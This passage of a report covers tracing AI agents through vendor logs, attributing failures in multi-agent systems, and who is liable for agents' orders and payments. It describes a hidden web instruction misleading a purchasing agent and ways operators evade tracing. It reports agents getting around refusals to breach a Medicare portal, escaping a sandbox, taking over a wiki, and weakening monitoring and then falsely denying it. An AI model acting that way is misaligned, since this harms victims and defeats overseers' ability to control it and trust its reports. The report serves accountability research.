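where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Removing 10 features gives a 19 percent chance, and removing 15 gives 50 percent. To be certain, the operator must remove 28. The authority chooses features that the agent needs for its task, so each removal should also make the agent less useful.

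Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and hacking exercises, with five secret features each time. In one attack, the operator rephrased everything. In another, it knew the full list of features and rewrote each one it found:

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Found without evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Innocent sessions that matched |
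|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeated the method in most conversations, because a short message expresses each feature only once or twice, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. But with nine planted features, the vendor still found 84.7 percent of the rewritten conversations, and the rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers.

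Even a false-match rate of 1.5 percent produces about 150 innocent matches for one guilty session if 10,000 conversations are active during the search period. A stricter rule, requiring six of the nine features to match, reduces this to about 20 but finds only 79 percent of the marked conversations. The authority could also test the same agent again with a new secret set. At the 1.5 percent rate, only about two innocent accounts would match both times if false matches are independent and each account has one conversation. Chocron and colleagues rightly treat the result as a ranked list for people to review, since suspending an account because of one semantic match would be reckless.

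An operator that knows the rules can also escape tracing completely by dropping every session that contains enough of the listed features. In the tests, this meant dropping 84 percent of ordinary conversations, 46 percent of ordinary web pages and 43 percent of ordinary hacking sessions. Losing that many conversations would make a customer support agent useless, but a fraudster who can start thousands of them for almost nothing might accept the loss.

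These rates are rough. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find, and the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions.

### The vendor's word

A match shows that a model working for a particular account read the planted text, but not that the account's agent carried out the attack. An employee of the translation service could have pasted the same reply into a chatbot. Sending the planted text only to the attacker reduces this risk. The account holder may also be a victim, if a web page hijacked the agent or a thief used the account.

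The evidence also comes entirely from the vendor. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor searches honestly and keeps accurate records. They exclude vendors that collude with the operator, and operators that run a model on their own machines, where there is no vendor to ask. The authority can get a timestamp for a hash of the secret features before it plants them, so that it could prove it did not choose them afterwards to fit a suspect.

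Even an honest vendor's records can have gaps. In November 2025, OpenAI split an internal service into several smaller ones and left out a setting, so some events never reached the audit logs of its developer platform. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring of those logs, and OpenAI learned of the gap only when customers reported it in February 2026. A trace would search records of model calls rather than these audit logs, but a similar mistake in those records could leave the responsible account out of the results.

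### Which agent failed, and at which step

Once a trace leads to the right operator, the operator may find that several agents worked on the task. Suppose the company's purchasing system consists of a planner, a researcher and a buyer:

1. The planner asks the researcher to compare translation services.
2. The researcher reads a web page with a hidden instruction and reports that the contract needs a German version.
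3. The planner passes this on.
4. The buyer orders a German translation.
5. The researcher confirms that the order matches its report.

*Failure attribution* means finding the agent responsible for a failure and the *decisive step*, usually defined as the earliest mistake that caused it. Here, the researcher is the responsible agent and step 2 is the decisive step. A method that returns step 5 identifies the right agent but the wrong step, and one that returns step 4 identifies a symptom instead of the cause.

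*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first large test of tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it, using failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Each log is labeled with the agent at fault, the decisive step and the reason. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. The step is harder to identify partly because a log has many more steps than agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that improving one score does not necessarily improve the other.

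The 2025 figures are a poor guide to today's models, and researchers have since tried other approaches. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores every action and picks the lowest-scoring one as the decisive step. It uses 184 failed runs and compares the method with AgenTracer, a model trained for this task on about 2,500 failed runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports how often a method comes within a fixed number of steps of the right answer. A near miss is useful to an engineer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but in a dispute it could lead to the wrong firm being blamed, because the next step may belong to another firm's agent.

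*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that language models often confuse symptoms with causes when asked to find which agent is at fault. Its method divides responsibility among agents using *Shapley values*, a technique from game theory that adds participants one at a time and averages the difference each makes over every possible sequence. Suppose the wrong order, which cost 200 euros, required both the researcher's false report and the planner's failure to check it. Whichever mistake is added second accounts for the whole loss, and each comes second in half of the sequences, so each agent's share is 100 euros.

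This division measures causes rather than duties, and it is odd to assign the planner half the loss if it had no duty to check the report. If the company runs all three agents, the division may not matter legally, because the mistake is the company's whichever agent is at fault. If another firm runs the researcher, liability depends on what that firm promised, and whoever planted the hidden instruction may be liable for more than either firm. Du and Chen's method handles this better because it identifies which agent breached a registered duty, but someone has to write those duties in advance.

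All of these methods also start from a full transcript of a failed run. When agents from several firms work together, each firm may have only its own part of the transcript, and the agents' software may not have recorded everything, as Dai and colleagues found with SWE-agent. An attribution method can't find a decisive step that is missing from the transcript.

### The breach of a Medicare data portal

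In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicines. The agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament, and Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, gives the dates on which the cyber agency and the public learned of it:

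| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the national cyber security agency learns of the email |
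| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it |

The government learned of the breach only in September because it had not noticed it and OpenAI was slow to report it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had also missed the breach for up to 54 days, until a review of past agent runs uncovered it, and then waited at least another 29 days to report it. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that it should have told those affected much sooner.

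The email then went to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff did not see it the day it arrived, and it took about nine days to reach the prime minister's office. These delays were short compared with OpenAI's, but they would matter in an ongoing attack. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, covers the duty to report such incidents and how agencies share information about them. The government is considering making reporting compulsory, which OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome.

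Tracing through a vendor could have helped after the discovery, but it would not have led to an earlier one, because a trace begins when a victim notices something. By October, OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehaving agents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. If a victim can supply a unique string and a time, the vendor can search a few minutes of logs instead of all that data.

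The parties agreed on who was responsible before the public had evidence of what had happened. The prime minister said an agent had got around repeated refusals and gained unauthorised access. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the site sent visitors to a page that needed no login, so the agent might have gone where the site directed it. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

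OpenAI's email, which became public later, describes a more serious incident, in which the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions, created a small test file, and read parts of internal program files and settings. Services Australia's staff confirmed that the weakness existed. The email is fairly strong evidence of these actions because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own agent's offence. It is weaker evidence for its reassuring claim that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. To check that claim, an investigator would want to compare OpenAI's log of the agent's requests with the server's log of what it returned.

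### When the vendor is also the suspect

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both the model's vendor and the agent's operator. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest, which is hardest to accept in such a case because the victim has to ask the suspect to search its own records.

Nolan (2026) reports another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

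Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without the vendor's help. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used the public records of a website-scanning service to find agents that had attacked an Australian health agency and two American data sites in May and June. Martin describes how Transluce linked these agents to groups that others had already attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was investigating, which confirmed only part of the link. The method also works only when an agent happens to use a service that publishes its traffic.

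An operator could instead ask the agent what it did, but the answer is poor evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. A confession is no more reliable than a denial, because both are text that a model generates, and either can be wrong with or without anything like an intention to deceive. Either can help an investigator decide where to look, but the proof has to come from records that the agent could not write or change.

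### Records that might have shortened the inquiries

None of these investigations tested what better records would have achieved, so the right-hand column below is inference:

| Incident | Main obstacle | Record that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI | A signature on every outgoing request, made by OpenAI's gateway |
| Medicare portal | Nobody noticed the breach for weeks | An alert when the server ran unexpected instructions or created an unexpected file, and a gateway log that flagged an agent's repeated attempts to get around refusals |
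| German wiki | OpenAI did not disclose what its staff knew | Signed requests, which would have let the wiki's owners name OpenAI themselves |
| False denial | The agent's account was untrue | A log of every change to the monitoring, written by software outside the agent's control |

Signed requests would have done little for the Medicare portal at first, because recording a caller's name in a log helps only if somebody reads it. But once the email arrived, Services Australia could have used the signatures to check its records for OpenAI's other visits without waiting for the company's review.

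The agent that attacked Hugging Face got around its sandbox and might have got around a gateway too. Its model calls would still have reached the vendor, so the vendor's log could have been the only record left on the caller's side.

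## What the records are worth in a dispute

A valid signature on the translation order shows a judge that somebody used the company's key. To make the company pay 200 euros, the judge also needs a legal reason to treat that use as the company's act. That reason comes from statutes, earlier court decisions and the parties' own agreement, not from cryptography.

### Who answers for a key

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, attributes an electronic signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". Either side may use any kind of evidence on this question, including evidence of how well a security procedure works. The translation service could offer the signed order, and the company could answer with evidence of a break-in. The judge then weighs the signature along with the other evidence.

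Courts do not always hold people responsible for what others do with their credentials. In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a woman was not bound by a sale someone else had offered through her eBay account without her permission, even if she had been careless with her password. eBay's terms made members responsible for everything done through their accounts, but she had agreed to those terms with eBay, not with the buyer.

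The translation service therefore needs its own clause with the company, rather than relying on what the company has promised its agent platform. The clause could require the company to pay for every order signed with a named key until the company reports the key stolen. This would also give the company a reason to guard the key and report a theft quickly.

### Contracts that no person read

The purchasing agent cannot itself owe the money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law that AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, so courts must assign responsibility to a user, developer, operator or other legal party.

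UETA defines an *electronic agent* as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing, so the fact that no employee saw an order is not a defence by itself. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is normally responsible for the results.

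E-SIGN, the 2000 US federal law on electronic signatures, is narrower. A court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, which leaves that question to UETA and general contract law.

UNCITRAL, the UN body for trade law, addressed the question more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not enough to change this. A further article covers a surprise that the other side should have noticed. The other side cannot rely on an action if

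- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other side knew this or should have known it.

Suppose a hidden line on a web page made the agent order a translation into German instead of English. If the translation service planted the line, it knew that the company did not expect the order. If a stranger planted it, the service usually had no way to know, because it never saw the employee's instruction. But if the company's signed mandate was titled "Contract translation into English", the company could argue that the service should have noticed the mismatch.

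Courts have a harder time deciding what a party "knew" when both sides used software. Singapore's highest court considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a trading platform led two customers' accounts to buy cryptocurrency from B2C2's program at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. Most of the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote. They found that he had not known of any mistake, and the platform lost. A language model has no comparable line of code to examine. A judge might ask what the operator expected in general, or might treat every text the model read as something the operator knew. These approaches could give opposite results.

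A service's operator is also responsible for its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The customer's evidence included a screenshot, which anyone can edit. But a civil court or tribunal usually decides only which account is more likely, so unsigned evidence can be enough.

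### Presumptions and how to rebut them

A *presumption* is a conclusion that a court must draw unless the other side disproves it. The EU's eIDAS Regulation, adopted in 2014 and amended in 2024, attaches presumptions to some electronic evidence if it is *qualified*, meaning that it comes from a provider that national authorities supervise and meets set technical requirements:

| Qualified evidence | Legal effect in the EU |
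|---|---|
| Signature of a person | Same effect as a handwritten signature |
| Seal of an organisation | Courts presume that the data is intact and its stated origin correct |
| Timestamp | Courts presume that the date and time are accurate and the data intact |
| Registered delivery | Courts presume that the named sender sent the data, that the named addressee received it, and that the data and times are correct |
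| Electronic ledger | Courts presume that the records are intact and in the right order |

Under eIDAS, only a natural person can sign, so a company whose agent places orders would use a seal. Publishing the key on the company's own website, as the receipt format XAIP allows, does not make the seal qualified. A court cannot reject a signature or seal just because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on an unqualified one has to persuade the judge that it is genuine.

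A presumption moves this burden to the other side. If the translation order carries a qualified seal, the company has to produce evidence against it, such as proof that an intruder controlled the sealing system that afternoon. The regulation leaves most effects of personal signatures to national law. German law treats a qualified signature as apparently authentic unless facts raise serious doubts about whether the key's holder made the statement. Italian law presumes that the holder used the signing device unless the holder proves otherwise.

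In cryptography, non-repudiation means that a signature resists denial because nobody without the private key could have made it. In law, however, the company may deny anything, and the rules determine who has to prove what. A court can therefore accept the company's denial even when the signature verifies, for instance because the company shows that its key was stolen. It can also enforce an unsigned order, perhaps because the company paid for nine earlier orders placed in the same way.

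These presumptions do not cover the meaning or quality of a text. A qualified seal on the German order would not prove that the employee wanted German, and a qualified timestamp on the translation would not prove that anyone had revised it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of logs

The AI Act is the main EU law that requires logs of AI systems, but this requirement applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The provider that develops the system and the organisation that deploys it must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months.

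The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The logging articles do not require logs to be tamper-evident. The Act's separate security duty concerns outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, not a company that edits its own log. The Act also does not require both sides of a call to keep matching records. If a bank's credit agent calls an outside service for data, the bank must keep its own logs, but the service must do so only if it also provides or deploys a high-risk system.

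An agent that buys translations would not normally be high-risk, so neither party to the 200-euro dispute would have to keep logs under these rules. Even for a high-risk system, six months is a short time to keep evidence for a contract dispute, since a contract claim in Germany can usually be brought for at least three years.

### Paying for the wrong thing

Payment law has the most detailed rules on who loses money when an order goes wrong. These rules distinguish payments the customer authorised from unauthorised ones.

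In the United States, Regulation E sets the main rules on consumer debit cards and bank transfers. According to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two banking days usually loses at most 50 dollars. If a disputed transfer goes to court, the bank must prove that the customer authorised it, and customers cannot sign away their rights under the law behind the regulation.

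But if a customer gives someone access to their account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Colliander reports that neither regulators nor courts have decided whether this exception covers AI agents.

The customer could lose either way. If the agent is a mere tool, the customer made the transfer, and if the firm that runs the agent made it, the customer had given that firm access. The customer has a stronger case if the agent was hijacked, because they can argue that the attacker started the transfer and never had permission. The bank would reply that the customer had opened the channel the instruction came through, and a copy of the hostile web page could then decide the case.

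US consumers can also dispute a credit card charge for goods or services that did not arrive as agreed. Regulation E gives them no such right for debit cards, although a card network's own rules may. Under those rules, the customer's bank can start a *chargeback*, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank unless the merchant produces convincing evidence. A delivery record helps the merchant rebut a claim that an order never arrived, but not a claim that it differed from its description.

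In the EU, if a customer denies making a payment, the second Payment Services Directive requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. The bank's record that the card was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A business customer and its bank can agree to drop these rules, so the company in the translation dispute should check its contract. For most online payments, EU law also ties the authentication to a particular amount and payee. The authentication does not cover what was bought, so the bank's evidence would be the same for an English translation as for a German one.

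The hardest cases involve an agent that had permission to pay but bought the wrong thing. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that gives its agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. In Wagman's view, existing procedures may offer some remedies but do not settle who should bear the loss.

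### Banks, merchants and regulators in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay merchants but requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman reports that OpenAI's terms make merchants responsible for delivery and returns and preserve existing card protections. Wagman expects the approval requirement to disappear because it makes an agent little more than a faster checkout button.

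Several large US banks have tried to settle the question by contract:

| Bank | Position |
|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Treats an outside agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its permission |
| JPMorgan Chase | Forbids outsiders to log in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an agent in bears all losses |
| Citi | Does not let outside agents log in or make payments; the customer bears the loss even if the agent leaks the login details or someone hacks it |
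| Bank of America | Restricts agents while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account |

These positions come from Colliander and from Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan state that their terms apply only as far as the law allows. Citi's term on hacked agents looks especially doubtful when applied to consumers, because a customer whose login is stolen from an agent's provider has not given the thief access.

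Wells Fargo's new section took effect on 24 November. According to the text quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank treats an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer "without further verification". The customer must also withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it on request. A spokesperson told American Banker that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see when they do. Colliander also quotes a consultant who asks what happens if the customer does everything right but the agent carries on.

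A customer who withdraws an agent's authority remains liable until the withdrawal reaches the bank, so they need proof that it did. A record from the agent's provider would show only that the customer had switched off the agent there. The best evidence would be a signed, timestamped confirmation from the bank.

Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) treats a human delegate's transactions as authorised by the customer, including those the customer "did not want or intend". But every delegate must have a separate username, so the bank can tell who acted. If an agent uses the customer's own login, the username doesn't show which of them acted. The agreement also sends most disputes to arbitration and warns that customers may have less *discovery* there (the procedure for obtaining the other side's documents). A customer who needs the bank's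 logs to prove that an agent was hijacked could therefore have trouble getting them.

The banks have commercial as well as legal reasons for caution, because agents could move customers' idle savings to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that paying 3 percent on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo 47 billion dollars a year. Citi's new terms do not apply to its own AI agents.

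Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions at first, according to Albu, but they have since begun to examine the liability terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is looking into whether the large banks are shifting losses unfairly.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should pay when their software goes beyond its instructions. Consumers would benefit from this rule, but they would have to show what the instructions were.

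The card networks have put much of their effort into better evidence, such as EMVCo's planned register of what consumers authorised. Merchants would probably gain most from a rule that makes a verified order final, because they can now lose a payment to a chargeback after they have delivered.

### Should the records decide who pays?

One approach makes the principal or the operator pay for what its agent does, whatever the logs show. The argument for this is that the operator has control, since it chooses the model, sets its permissions and holds the keys and logs, while an injured outsider can do none of this. A fixed rule is also easy to apply and does not reward a party for losing its records. UETA's treatment of software as a tool lends some support to this approach, and the banks' terms go further by putting the loss on the customer.

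The other approach uses the evidence to determine who caused the loss. Its supporters can point out that a fixed rule punishes innocent parties. If a hostile website misled the purchasing agent, it may be that neither the company nor the agent's operator was careless. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can prevent. Wagman, who founded an AI company, would instead decide in advance who bears the loss, perhaps by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When card networks introduced chips, they made whichever party had not adopted them pay for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave banks and shops a reason to upgrade.

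The choice changes what a good record is worth. Suppose one order in a hundred leads to a dispute, and a signed record raises the translation service's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. For a 200-euro order, the record is worth

0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1 euro.

That is easily enough to pay for a signature, but not for an hour of a lawyer's time to document the revision. If the company must pay for its agent's orders regardless of fault, the service gains nothing from a record of who misled the agent, but it still needs evidence that the order came from the company's agent. The company has a reason to keep records so that it can recover the money from its operator or from whoever planted the hostile text.

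When liability depends on the evidence, both sides have more reason to keep records that help them and to avoid creating records that could hurt them. A service that often skips the second revision is better off without a detailed log. US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit, but they can presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. Under this rule, courts cannot penalise a firm for a log it never made.

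The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats missing evidence more strictly. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the maker can rebut that presumption. The directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so it would not help a company that received a bad translation.

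A similar rule for agents would combine the two approaches. The operator would pay unless it could clear itself with evidence that it did not control alone, such as the service's receipt or a witnessed log. This would reward operators for keeping good records without letting them benefit from missing ones. A fixed rule is probably better for small consumer purchases, where collecting the evidence costs more than the loss.

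### The 200 euros under each rule

| The company's argument | The company answers for its agent whatever the logs show | Liability follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We never ordered it" | It pays if the service proves that its agent placed the order | It can also argue that somebody else caused the order |
| "We ordered something else" | It pays for what the agent ordered | The payer depends on who caused the error |
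| "You never delivered" | The rule does not help the service | The service needs proof of delivery |
| "You did not do the work" | The rule does not help the service | The result depends on who must prove the work |

In the first dispute, even the strictest rule requires evidence of origin, because the company is liable only for what its own agent does. If a thief used the key on another machine, the order did not come from that agent, and the company would owe the money only if a contract or statute also made it liable for use of the key.

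If the agent ordered German by mistake, the company will probably have to pay under either approach, unless the service caused the mistake or should have noticed it. Contract law generally goes by what a party communicated, and the agent asked for German. The employee's instruction matters more if the company brings a claim against a separate operator. That operator might owe the 200 euros if its software misread a clear instruction, but perhaps not if the employee wrote something as vague as "get this ready for the Berlin office".

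Holding the company responsible for its agent does not settle whether the service delivered the translation. Under UETA, a message normally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if nobody notices it. An electronic acknowledgement from that system proves that something arrived, but does not by itself prove that the contents match what the service sent, so it should include a hash of the translation. In the EU, the translation service could rely on the presumption of receipt if it used a qualified delivery service, and the company would then have to disprove receipt.

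For the missing revision, a fixed rule could instead make the service responsible for its model and its subcontractors. The company would still have to prove that the promised work was missing, even though the service holds nearly all the evidence. The contract can reverse this burden by making the service refund 50 euros unless it delivers the first draft, the revised text and the reviser's signed statement. The service would then have a reason to document each revision as it happens. To claim the refund, the company would only have to check whether any of the three documents was missing.
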